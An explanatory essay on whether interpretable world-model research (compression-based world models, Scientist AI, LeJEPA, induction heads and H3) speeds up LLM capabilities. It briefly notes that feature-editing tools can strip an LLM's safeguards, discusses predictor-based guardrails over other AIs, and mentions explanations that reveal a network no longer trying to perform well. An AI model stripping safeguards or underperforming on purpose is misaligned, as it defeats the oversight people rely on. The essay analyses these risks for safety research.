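# Do Capability Gains from Interpretable World-Model Learning Create Dual-Use Risk for Large Language Models?

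## The terms and the argument in outline

Interpretable world-model learning is the attempt to train AI systems to model some part of the world in a form people can read. Much of the interest in it comes from safety research, since engineers can check a readable world model for errors before anyone relies on it. The dual-use question arises because the methods that make the world model readable may also make it more accurate, and anyone can use a published method.

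Suppose a small research group wants software that forecasts power grid failures in a way the grid's operators can follow and check. The group finds a training method that turns sensor records into a short list of named quantities and rules, such as the load on each line, the limit of each line, and where the current goes when a line trips. It publishes the method, and a year later a chatbot company adapts it for its next language model, which learns more from the same data than its predecessor did. The company may not keep the readable part. If it doesn't, the group's work will have helped produce a stronger chatbot that is no easier to check than the last one.

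Whether this is a real danger depends on several separate claims, and on words that different writers use differently.

### Language models and world models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns the probability of each token given the ones before it. Multiplied together, those probabilities give the probability of a whole passage:

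p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

After "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", a trained network puts most of its probability on "tea" and "coffee" and almost none on "gravel".

A world model is a learned model that predicts how some part of the world behaves. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out actions there first. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) attributes the current use in machine learning to a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the technical notion as a rule that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. In a warehouse, the state might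 be the positions of the boxes, the action a robot's push, and the prediction the boxes' new positions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

Because the term is used loosely, two papers can both report strong progress on "world models" even though their results can't be compared. Chu and colleagues point out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated video looks, while someone in reinforcement learning (training by reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task.

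The most important distinction is between two kinds of world model. The first is a separate component that its builders included deliberately and can identify. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford, uses the term in this sense. It contrasts a language model, which predicts what comes next in text, with a world model, which predicts how an environment may change when someone acts on it. The second kind is a structure that forms inside a network during training for some other task, so researchers have to search for it.

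What would count as finding one? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that researchers can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Camera images go in, motor commands come out, and in between the network has some pattern of internal activity. The real living room is the world, W; a simplified floor plan with the robot's position marked on it is the candidate model, M. The network contains M if a simple function, for instance a linear one, can read the floor plan off the internal activity, and the answer matches what a simple description of the real room would give. Write α for the camera, f₁ for the first half of the network's computation, g for the reading function and φ for the description of the room, and the condition is

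φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the right-hand side means: photograph the room, run half the network, read off the plan.

Li and colleagues add that a network holding the floor plan has learned it only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the camera image. This condition matters for text because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of geography and social relations.

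Under their definition, good performance also doesn't prove that a system has a world model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a stored table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. Researchers disagree about a similar question for LLMs. Quanta's September 2025 article sides with those who think that LLMs mostly learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that happen to work. It cites a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from board games, because they could recover the state of the board from a network trained only on sequences of Othello moves. The claim that an LLM contains a world model is therefore a hypothesis about that particular network until someone tests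 it.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A system is interpretable by design if its makers build or train it so that people can read its internal parts. For example, a small decision tree for loan applications might check whether income is above one figure and debts are below another, and a reader can follow the same branches the program takes. The alternative is to use outside tools to explain a finished network that nobody designed to be read.

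The two can be hard to tell apart. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing whether the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. Some designs only partly pass this test because they let information bypass the readable parts through a side channel. This protects performance, and the survey still classes these designs as interpretable by design, though it acknowledges that they give up some of their structure in exchange.

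Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internals to find the algorithms it runs. Two of its terms recur throughout the debate.

A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a network that represents a recognisable concept. The classic example is the "sentiment neuron", which Li and colleagues also use as an example of a very small world model. In 2017, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, although they hadn't trained the network to detect sentiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists simpler examples from the same period, such as units that track open quotation marks, brackets or line length.

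A *circuit* is a small set of connected network parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The usual first example is the induction head, which Barez and colleagues use several times as a case study. It acts when, for example, a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once and the word "Mrs" comes up again. One part of the circuit has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Dalloway" is marked with "Mrs". Another part finds that earlier "Dalloway", and the circuit raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next.

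The two remaining terms describe most attempts at readability. A *sparse* representation uses a few active elements out of many, as a library catalogue describes a book by three subject headings out of ten thousand. The opposite is a list of a thousand numbers that are all in use but have no meaning individually. A model's activity can be sparse, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity in this form. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes a sparse autoencoder as a small two-layer network with a penalty that favours sparse activity in its hidden layer. A model's wiring can also be sparse, as in weight-sparse transformers, which have most of their connections fixed at zero.

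A *structured* representation has separate parts for separate things, and explicit relations between them. Zhu's robotics example replaces a raw camera image with a list of object poses, meaning where each object is and which way it faces. Both can describe the same kitchen, but a person can look up the cup in the list. Neither sparsity nor structure guarantees that people can read a representation. They may be unable to name the active elements of a sparse code or make sense of the categories in a structured one.

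### Three meanings of "dual use"

In export-control law, where the term is oldest, dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civil and military applications. A standard example is a machine tool that cuts turbine blades for both airliners and fighter jets. Zhang and colleagues use the term in nearly this sense when they call world models dual use. They expect the technology to make capable autonomous systems cheaper, which would let countries or groups with fewer resources gain a military advantage.

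AI researchers more often use "dual-use" to refer to *misuse*, in which someone turns a method or system built for good ends to harmful ones. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, gives an example from interpretability. Tools that locate and edit individual features can help developers align a model with human values, but someone with other intentions can use them to make it invade privacy or to deepen its biases. An attacker who understands how a model reaches its decisions can also find its weak points faster. Rescorla (2026) calls AI as a whole dual-use because attackers can use it directly to produce misleading or dangerous content.

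In the power-grid story, "dual-use" refers to *acceleration*, in which safety research also speeds up the development of more capable AI. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. A capability externality is an increase in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose. This concern came up in 2025 in the comments on *Research Agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposes building a standalone, human-readable world model. One commenter liked the plan but worried that others would combine the underlying advance with systems that learn to act by reward. The post's author agreed that workable sketches of the algorithms were "obviously dual-use" and opposed publishing them openly.

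The survey on LLM safety covers misuse under the heading "dual-use" and acceleration under a separate heading. The two differ in substance, because misuse requires someone with a harmful or at least reckless purpose, while acceleration can do harm even if everyone uses the method for something ordinary, like a better chatbot. A licence that forbids a list of harmful uses therefore applies clearly to misuse but much less clearly to acceleration.

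### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that interpretable world-model learning is a dual-use risk for LLMs is an argument about acceleration. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Work on readable models of the world raises the capability of AI systems, by at least one of two routes: (a) a readable model is also a better predictor, or (b) understanding how a network works suggests how to design a better one.
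2. On route (a), the readable structure gains more in performance than it costs.
3. The gain carries over to LLMs.
4. The added capability does more harm than the added understanding prevents.
5. Restricting the work would reduce that harm at acceptable cost.

People who say that the research "is dual use" may be asserting any of three conclusions, each resting on the one before. The weakest is that the research makes LLMs more capable. It needs premise 3 together with at least one working route:

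((1a and 2) or 1b) and 3

Adding premise 4 leads to the conclusion that the research does net harm. This premise concerns differential progress, which is how much safety advances relative to capability. Adding premise 5 as well leads to the conclusion that somebody ought to restrict the work.

| If this is false | What the argument loses | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: readable models predict better | The route through prediction; premise 2 then has no work to do | The route through design, and everything after it |
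| 1b: understanding suggests better designs | The route through design | The route through prediction, provided premise 2 holds |
| Both 1a and 1b | All three conclusions | The possibility of misuse |
| 2: structure gains more than it costs | The route through prediction | The route through design |
| 3: gains carry over to LLMs | All three conclusions, as far as they concern LLMs | Stronger world models in robots and simulators, with whatever risks those bring |
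| 4: added capability does more harm than understanding prevents | Net harm, and with it the case for restriction | The finding that LLMs become more capable |
| 5: restriction helps at acceptable cost | The case for restriction | Net harm, for which someone would have to find another remedy |

Losing a conclusion here means only that this argument no longer supports it. LLMs may well become more capable for reasons unrelated to readable models.

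The two routes also differ in how much premise 3 requires. The route through prediction typically produces a readable model of a grid or a kitchen, and much has to happen before a chatbot benefits. On the route through design, the network under study may already be an LLM, in which case little more has to happen. This route also does not require a readable system. Researchers can work out how part of an ordinary opaque network functions after training, then use what they learn to improve the next one.

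The strongest conclusion needs so many steps that a person can find every premise plausible and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. If someone assigns a probability of 70% to each of 1a, 1b and 2, treats them as independent, and assigns 70% to each later premise on the assumption that the earlier steps hold, then the probability that at least one route works is about 85%. The probability is then 59% that LLMs gain, 42% that there is net harm, and 29% that the case for restriction holds. These numbers are invented, but the probability falls with each later premise that is less than certain.

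The premises are also matters of degree. A gain of half a per cent in some LLM's accuracy would satisfy the first three, but would leave very little capability to weigh against the understanding gained in premise 4. The size of the gain therefore matters as much as its existence. In premise 5, "restricting" can mean anything from leaving a few details out of a paper to not doing the research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), written by researchers in the field, includes related questions among its open problems: how to mitigate the downside risks of the field's own work, and how to communicate results so as to minimise their misuse.

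Misuse requires a separate argument. Using a feature-editing tool to strip the safeguards from an existing LLM does not make it better at predicting anything, so the resulting harm does not depend on premises 1 to 3. An argument from misuse must instead show that the method would give people with harmful purposes something they could not easily get elsewhere. It also needs its own versions of premises 4 and 5.

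## Why a readable world model might also predict better

Premise 1a, that a readable model also predicts better, rests on a link between compression and prediction. A model that compresses some data well also predicts it well. If the most compact description of the data is readable, then a search for compact descriptions will find models that are both readable and accurate. The link between compression and prediction is mathematical, so most of the disagreement is about the empirical conjecture that compact descriptions tend to be readable.

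### Description length

Suppose Ann wants to send Ben a long record of events in as few bits as possible. They agree on a model that assigns a probability to every possible next event, and they use short codewords for likely events and long ones for unlikely events. With the best code, an event of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. An event with probability 99% takes only about 0.0145 bits, which is possible because over a long record a good code can share one bit among many near-certain events.

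Ben also needs the model, so the full cost of the message has two parts:

description length = L(model) + L(data | model)

The part for the data measures how well the model predicts, because the record is shorter when the model gives high probability to what actually happens. Developers minimise the same quantity, averaged over tokens, when they train an LLM on text. The part for the model guards against memorising. A model that lists everything that happened fits the past perfectly, but the list makes this part long.

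Another example is a lamp with a switch. At each step, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch. Pressing it toggles the lamp, and not pressing it leaves the lamp as it was. In a random 1% of steps, the lamp does the opposite. Ben already has the record of presses, and Ann wants to send him the lamp's state at each of 10,000 steps.

If her model ignores the switch, the lamp looks like a series of coin tosses and each step costs 1 bit, or 10,000 bits in all. Suppose instead that she spends 200 bits to state the rule: flip the old state if someone pressed, leave it otherwise, and expect 1% errors. Each step then costs

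−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits

and the total is about 200 + 808 = 1,008 bits.

| Model | Bits to state it | Bits for 10,000 steps | Total | Next step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the switch | about 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| List every outcome | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 50% |
| The toggle rule | 200 | 808 | 1,008 | 99% |
| A network of 1,000 weights that has learned the rule | 16,000 | 808 | 16,808 | 99% |

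The rule can be stated in one sentence, and it also predicts better. But it is worth stating only when there is enough data, because on a record of fewer than about 218 steps, a description that ignores the switch is shorter.

The network in the last row, with 16 bits for each weight, predicts exactly as well as the rule. The rule's only advantage is that it takes fewer bits to state, which matters less as the data grow. Over 100 million steps, both models need about 8.1 million bits for the data, and the network's extra 15,800 bits add only 0.2%. The lamp example therefore shows that a readable model can beat one that has missed the structure, but not that it beats an opaque model that has found it.

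Short models do have one further advantage, which is a guarantee about new data. If a model takes L bits to state in a language that people fixed beforehand, and they test it on n independent samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

future error ≤ error so far + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If we treat the lamp's 10,000 steps as independent samples and set δ at 1%, the 200-bit rule has a future error of at most about 9.5%. The bound for the 10,000-bit list is 59%, which is worse than guessing. An opaque network can still predict new data well, but this formula doesn't guarantee that it will if every weight counts towards L.

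### A standalone world model

Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, built a research programme on this link. In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he argued that being able to read and edit a powerful AI's world model would be enough to align it, even if its goals and plans stayed opaque. People could find a concept such as "what this person wants" in the world model and train the AI to aim at that instead of an easily measured stand-in.

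The essay also gives a reason to expect readability and capability to go together. A planner, a set of habits and a memory must all use the same world model, so its contents need a consistent format, and someone who worked out that format could read the whole model at once. If the world model were tangled, the other parts of the system couldn't share it, and the system would be less capable. Ruthenis conceded that the LLMs of the time did not look like this. After researchers edited a model's stored facts to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower placed it in Rome, but its text about Rome didn't include the tower. He suspected that a unified world model becomes useful only at higher levels of capability, or that researchers had failed to find an existing one.

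His 2025 post *Research Agenda* proposes building a world model with no agent attached, and drops the idea of reading one inside an AI. He wants the model to be powerful enough to contain answers to very hard scientific problems.

People can hold only a few items in mind at once, but they understand economies and large computer programs by dividing them into parts, understanding each part, and then treating it as a unit. Ruthenis infers from this that the world itself allows such division, and calls the universe "well-abstracting".

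To make this precise, he relies on natural abstractions, a line of research into the high-level concepts that any efficient learner would arrive at. Roughly, a high-level variable is good if knowing its value makes the low-level parts independent of each other. For example, boats in a harbour rise and fall together, so one boat's height is informative about all the others. The high-level variable here is the tide level, which is the information the boats' heights share. Once it is known, one boat's height adds almost nothing about another's.

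A list of a hundred boats' heights repeats the tide a hundred times. Stating the tide once and then giving each boat's small deviation compresses the list. Ruthenis argues that the shortest lossless description of a large and varied dataset would do this at every level, storing each piece of shared information only once. It would therefore have the layered structure that people use to understand things.

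A short description could still be in a code that people can't read, so he proposes measuring length in a language they already read, such as Python. If some other language suits the world better, the compressor would have to define it in Python first, and the shortest definition would be a chain of small steps that a reader could follow. On his account, a neural network would need a long description, because the description would have to specify every weight separately.

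This last claim is weaker than it looks, because Ann can send a network without sending its weights. She and Ben start with identical copies of an untrained network and use them to predict each event. Ann then sends a correction, which is longer the more surprising the event was, and both update their copies in the same way. Ben ends up with the trained network, though the message contains only a training program and a series of corrections. The training program can be short, so if the network learns fast enough, this opaque description may be shorter than any readable one. Ruthenis doesn't prove otherwise.

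He divides the remaining work into three subproblems.

*Abstraction-learning* means finding the high-level variable, given many samples of the low-level ones. Ruthenis thinks the solution will split information into kinds, such as redundant and synergistic. Two thermometers in one room carry redundant information. Two switches that control the same stair light carry synergistic information, because you need to know both positions to tell whether the light is on. In 2025 he considered the theory well developed.

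He calls recognising a known abstraction in new low-level variables *truesight*. A pixel in a street camera's image may show part of a bus now and part of the pavement ten seconds later, so no fixed formula can identify buses from pixels. The system has to keep searching for a transformation of the data that reveals a familiar object. He said he understood this problem conceptually but had not formalised it.

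*Dataset assembly* arises because the other two depend on each other. A system needs many samples of buses to learn what a bus is, but it has to know what a bus is to pick out those samples. Some procedure must cut raw data into usable samples before either process can start, and in 2025 Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for such a procedure.

He has since reported very promising progress on mathematically defining a well-structured world model, which he regards as perhaps the hardest step. He estimates a 50% chance of having the necessary theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028, but acknowledges that outsiders have no metric for judging this. He also thinks that making the algorithm run in a feasible time could require an insight as big as deep learning, which might doom the project. So no system exists yet whose predictions could be compared with an LLM's.

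### Why compression worries its own advocates

Ruthenis offered small payments for useful ideas and objections, and in a footnote to *Research Agenda* he suggests sending hazardous ones privately. He gives the example of specific ideas for sufficiently powerful compression algorithms, which he calls "obviously dual-use" both there and in the comments.

The remark follows from his own argument. His plan makes the world model readable by choosing the language in which description length is measured. An algorithm that found very short descriptions in Python could presumably search for them in other languages too, and a company that cared only about prediction could drop the requirement that people can read the result. The commenter who worried about systems that learn to act by reward added that even a world model that wasn't a neural network would apparently have to surpass the best existing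 systems at learning from unlabelled data, and Ruthenis accepted the point.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced the same worry in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes its plan to find mechanistic explanations of why a trained network performs well, use them to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and then train against those predictions. The plan depends on every regularity in a computation having a good explanation, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the behaviour was. Christiano gives the second condition less than even odds, and puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

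A commenter replied that the plan looked clearly dual-use. Anyone who has a highly compressed explanation of how an AI performs a cognitive task can probably build a system that does it with far less computation. Suppose a network with a billion weights has learned long division, and an explanation reduces what it does to half a page of code. Someone could then run that code on a pocket calculator instead of using the network.

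How far this applies to ARC depends on whether its explanations would be compressed at all. The discussion of *Returning to ARC* describes ARC as wanting an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding and expecting to handle bigger networks by using more computing power, without ever dropping detail, even detail that is unnecessarily fine. One reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. The reply was that it should predict how often the program wins, with less computation than playing the games, and reveal when the program has stopped trying to play well, but that it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human. Such an explanation might be as large as the network, and nobody could learn a less computationally demanding way to play chess by reading it. The commenter's worry applies much more strongly to Ruthenis's plan, which aims for brevity.

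### Predictors without agents

Ruthenis hopes to make AI safe by building a world model without an agent. The best-known attempt to do this is Scientist AI, a design by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it.

A Scientist AI would combine a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. In the lamp world, someone might ask whether the lamp will be on after the next press, and the system would answer "99%". Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a system could help scientists and act as a guardrail for other AIs. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, so that the operator can block the action if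 the probability is too high.

The Scientist AI design is mathematically close to minimizing description length. If each theory's starting probability halves with every extra bit needed to state it, then after updating on the data, the most probable theory is the one with the smallest total of L(model) + L(data | model). The main difference is that a Scientist AI would keep many theories and weigh their answers, while Ruthenis wants a single description that people can study. Keeping many theories makes a Scientist AI more cautious when two of them fit equally well, but it also gives people more to read.

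The obvious objection is that someone else can add the agent. A short program could list the available actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carry out the best. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* recommends something similar for safety. It proposes extracting the world model, discarding the rest of the AI, and either training a new decision-maker on top of the model or writing a search procedure by hand. The same method would work for anyone who has the world model, including people who don't share Ruthenis's aims. A commenter on *Research Agenda* pointed out that developers had already done something like this with LLMs, when they took networks trained to predict text and almost immediately used reinforcement learning to turn them into agents.

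Adding a good agent to the predictor may take more than a short loop, because ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ plans, too many to ask about one by one. But the earlier essay treats general-purpose search as probably fairly simple, and the world model would already contain most of the knowledge a planner needs. Keeping the predictor separate from an agent therefore depends on who controls the predictor and what they let others connect to it. A laboratory that keeps a Scientist AI as an internal guardrail can maintain that separation, but the publisher of a method can't.

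Another objection is that a predictor without an agent would predict less well. A commenter on *Research Agenda* observed that there is no end to what one could learn about the world. A system could study the wrinkles in shirts indefinitely, including whether a sheep's diet affects the wrinkles in its wool. An agent's wants direct its attention to what is worth knowing. Ruthenis replied that people could direct the system by choosing its data, and that the human operator could supply the wants when using it. This seems workable for a model of power grids or cell biology, where somebody can say in advance which records matter, but it would be harder for a model of everything.

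### Whether anyone could find or read the shortest description

Every dataset has a shortest description, but no program can find it in every case. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, find each one's shortest description, and print the first string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. That short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

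In practice, this is a smaller problem for prediction than for readability. The 200-bit rule for the lamp was useful without a proof that it was the shortest possible, and any description better than its rivals improves prediction. But Ruthenis's argument that the description will consist of small, intelligible steps applies to the shortest description, or something near it. A search that stops early might produce a description that is short enough to predict well but still hard to understand.

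Ruthenis also appeals to a theorem that translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, however large the program. He takes this to mean that readability would add only a fixed overhead. But the theorem limits the length of the translated program, not the time it takes to discover a short program, and he thinks that discovery might require a new insight.

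Even the shortest possible description in Python might be unreadable. A ZIP file is shorter than the novel inside it, but no one can read the file. Compression removes redundancy that helps readers, such as repetition and characters' names. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code also produce programs that other programmers struggle to follow. Ruthenis expects some of this and believes that practical adjustments can deal with it, though they would make the description longer.

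A commenter on *Research Agenda* cited Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that computable predictors must be more complex to handle more complex data. Ruthenis answered that complex needn't mean incomprehensible. No one can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but a reader can find the article on tides and understand it. This is a fair reply, because the theorem constrains a predictor's size, not its arrangement. But Wikipedia's editors wrote and arranged it for readers, and a compression algorithm would not be optimizing for readability.

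### Symbols, structure and scale

People have long tried to make machines represent the world in symbols. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, employed people to enter common-sense facts and rules by hand. After decades of work on Cyc, LLMs built without such hand-entered rules proved far more useful for general tasks. Program induction, which tries to learn programs from examples, has had successes on small problems.

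Ruthenis attributes this record to symbols being a bad medium to learn in. A small change to a program usually breaks it, so a search can't improve it gradually, whereas a small change to a neural network's weights usually makes it slightly better or worse. He wants a process that ends with symbols, but leaves open how it gets there. A program-induction researcher who commented on *Research Agenda* couldn't see what advantage the new plan had, since the field had used neural networks in its searches for years and researchers had proposed layered, compositional representations decades ago. Ruthenis answered that he would draw on different theory, and moved the details to private messages. His explanation of the past failures is plausible, but it doesn't provide the missing search method.

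In a broader version of the objection, Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Chess programs using massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and statistical speech recognition overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. If the pattern holds here, researchers who insist on readable structure will fall behind those who scale up opaque networks. Premise 1a would then be false in practice, and companies would have little reason to adopt the method.

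Sutton's examples mostly involve structure that people put in by hand. In Ruthenis's plan, an algorithm discovers the structure using methods that improve as computing power grows, and people only read the result. Replying to a commenter who raised the bitter lesson, Ruthenis added that LLMs already learn approximately the right structure, and that the work of translating it into a programming language should stay roughly constant as models grow.

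If LLMs already contain the structure, as this defence claims, then a readable version is mainly a translation of something they have, and there's no strong reason to expect it to predict much better. The defence therefore makes the plan look feasible but less likely to raise capabilities. Another commenter guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a readable world model drawn from a hypothetical GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. If that is right, no company would adopt the readable version for its performance, although one might still adopt the compression algorithm.

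### When learned models recover the true structure

This leaves open whether training for prediction makes a network learn the world's true variables. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved a result on this question for one training method, LeJEPA. It belongs to a family of methods that learn by comparing internal representations rather than reconstructing every pixel of an image. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar representations to two related observations, such as neighbouring frames of a video. On its own, this would let the network give every input the same representation. LeJEPA prevents that by also requiring the representations, taken over all the data, to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in every direction.

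In the theorem's setting the world has hidden variables z, for instance the joint angles of a robot arm, and some unknown process turns them into images. Each variable is independent of the others, follows a bell curve, and drifts at random from one moment to the next:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next. Klindt and colleagues proved that LeJEPA's training objective reaches its best value only if the learned representation equals Qz, where z is the true variables and Q is an unknown rotation or reflection.

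The proof works by splitting each learned variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to 1. The correlation between its values at neighbouring moments is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear variable scores 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic scores 0.855. Any nonlinearity in the representation lowers the score, so the optimal representation is linear.

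They also proved a converse. If a world's variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a predictable part plus independent noise, the guarantee holds only when that distribution is Gaussian. Their experiments fit both results. On artificial data with up to 2,048 hidden variables, the learned representation accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance in the true ones. For a simulated arm with two joints, the figure reached 95% when the joint angles followed the Gaussian drift. When a trained controller moved the arm towards targets, the overall figure never exceeded 50%. The data from the controlled arm resembles how robots actually move, but it broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which failure mattered most.

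Learning the true variables did improve planning here. Klindt and colleagues had the arm move between 30 random pairs of start and goal by following a straight line in the learned representation. When the representation was learned from Gaussian data, the cost of these paths was statistically indistinguishable from the cost of paths planned with the true joint angles. Across their models, the cost fell as recovery of the true variables improved. This is some of the better evidence that a faithful world model is also a more capable one. A faithful model can still be hard to read, however, because an unknown rotation can mix the variables. If the true angles are a for the shoulder and b for the elbow, the network might represent them as (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, neither of which would mean anything to an engineer looking at the arm.

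*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) points out that this kind of mixing can leave predictions unchanged, and that no test based only on the distribution of the variables can detect it, since a rotated bell curve looks the same as before. Its method instead examines which observations each variable affects. Suppose sensors record two coordinates for the elbow and two for the hand. The shoulder angle affects all four coordinates and the elbow angle affects only the hand's two, which makes six dependencies. Each mixed variable affects all four, which makes eight. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies, which recovers the two real angles, except for their order and sign. The guarantee requires that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same set of observations, and that their effects don't happen to cancel.

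Engineers can apply DSReg to a network after training, which is the important detail for premise 1a. Zheng and colleagues report that it preserves predictive performance while improving control, image editing and the ability to read off the state of the world from a few examples. The resulting model has variables that a controller can change one at a time.

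## From understanding a network to building a better one

Premise 1b, that understanding how a network works suggests how to design a better one, can hold in three ways. Engineers might get an idea for a new design, find a fault they can fix, or read a signal off the network's internals and train on it. Researchers have published examples of all three, many with measurements. It is much harder to tell how much of each improvement came from understanding the network, because the engineers also had other ideas and tools.

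### An induction head, step by step

Almost all LLMs are transformers, networks whose *attention heads* carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. At each position, a head scores the relevance of all earlier positions, then passes on a mixture of their contents, weighted by the scores. The induction head, which completed "Mrs" with "Dalloway" in the earlier example, depends on two such heads in different layers.

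Suppose the text so far is "red 7 blue 4 red", and the model has to predict what comes next. In an early layer, one head has already copied into each position a note of the token before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | 7 | blue | 4 | red |
| Note from the early head | none | after "red" | after "7" | after "blue" | after "4" |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is "red", so the head looks for a position with the note "after red". It finds position 2, where the token is "7", and raises the probability that "7" comes next. The induction head depends on notes written by the earlier head, which is why researchers at the AI company Anthropic found induction heads in models with two layers but not in models with one.

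The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is a small algorithm rather than a stored table of common word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second pass, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

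They also proposed a much larger hypothesis, that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to predict better as it sees more of a text. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In a short window early in training, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models they had only correlations, and they described their case as circumstantial.

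### From induction heads to H3, Hyena and Mamba

Attention is expensive for long texts. Because each token is compared with every earlier one, a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it with each token:

stateₜ = A × stateₜ₋₁ + B × tokenₜ

The model computes its output from the state, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022 such models did well on audio but were clearly worse than transformers on language.

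Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction-head task, a model reads 30 tokens and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "red 7 blue 4" and must give the partner of the last token. They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve them accounts for most in-context learning. On the induction-head task, two-layer attention models scored 100%. Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 35.6% and 6.8%; guessing would score 5%.

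Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities. They could not reliably remember a token because of what came just before it, or compare tokens far apart in the text. The new layer, H3, supplies both by combining two state-space models with multiplication:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, each with its own learned weights. In the example above, the short memory still holds "red" when "7" arrives. The first multiplication acts as a gate that lets "7" into the long memory because it follows "red". When "red" appears again at the end, the second multiplication acts as another gate and lets "7" out. H3 scored 100% on the induction-head task and 99.8% on associative recall.

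Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits a model needs to encode each token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers |
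|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | does not apply |

H3 alone closed most of the gap to the transformer. The hybrid with two attention layers had a more striking result, beating the transformer by 1.0. But using H3 in the hybrid improved the result by only 0.2 over using the older Gated State Spaces design, which was not built around induction heads.

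The paper also introduced FlashConv, a faster way to run state-space models on graphics processors. It doubled their speed on a benchmark of long sequences and let Fu and colleagues train hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. FlashConv came from knowledge of hardware, not from interpretability.

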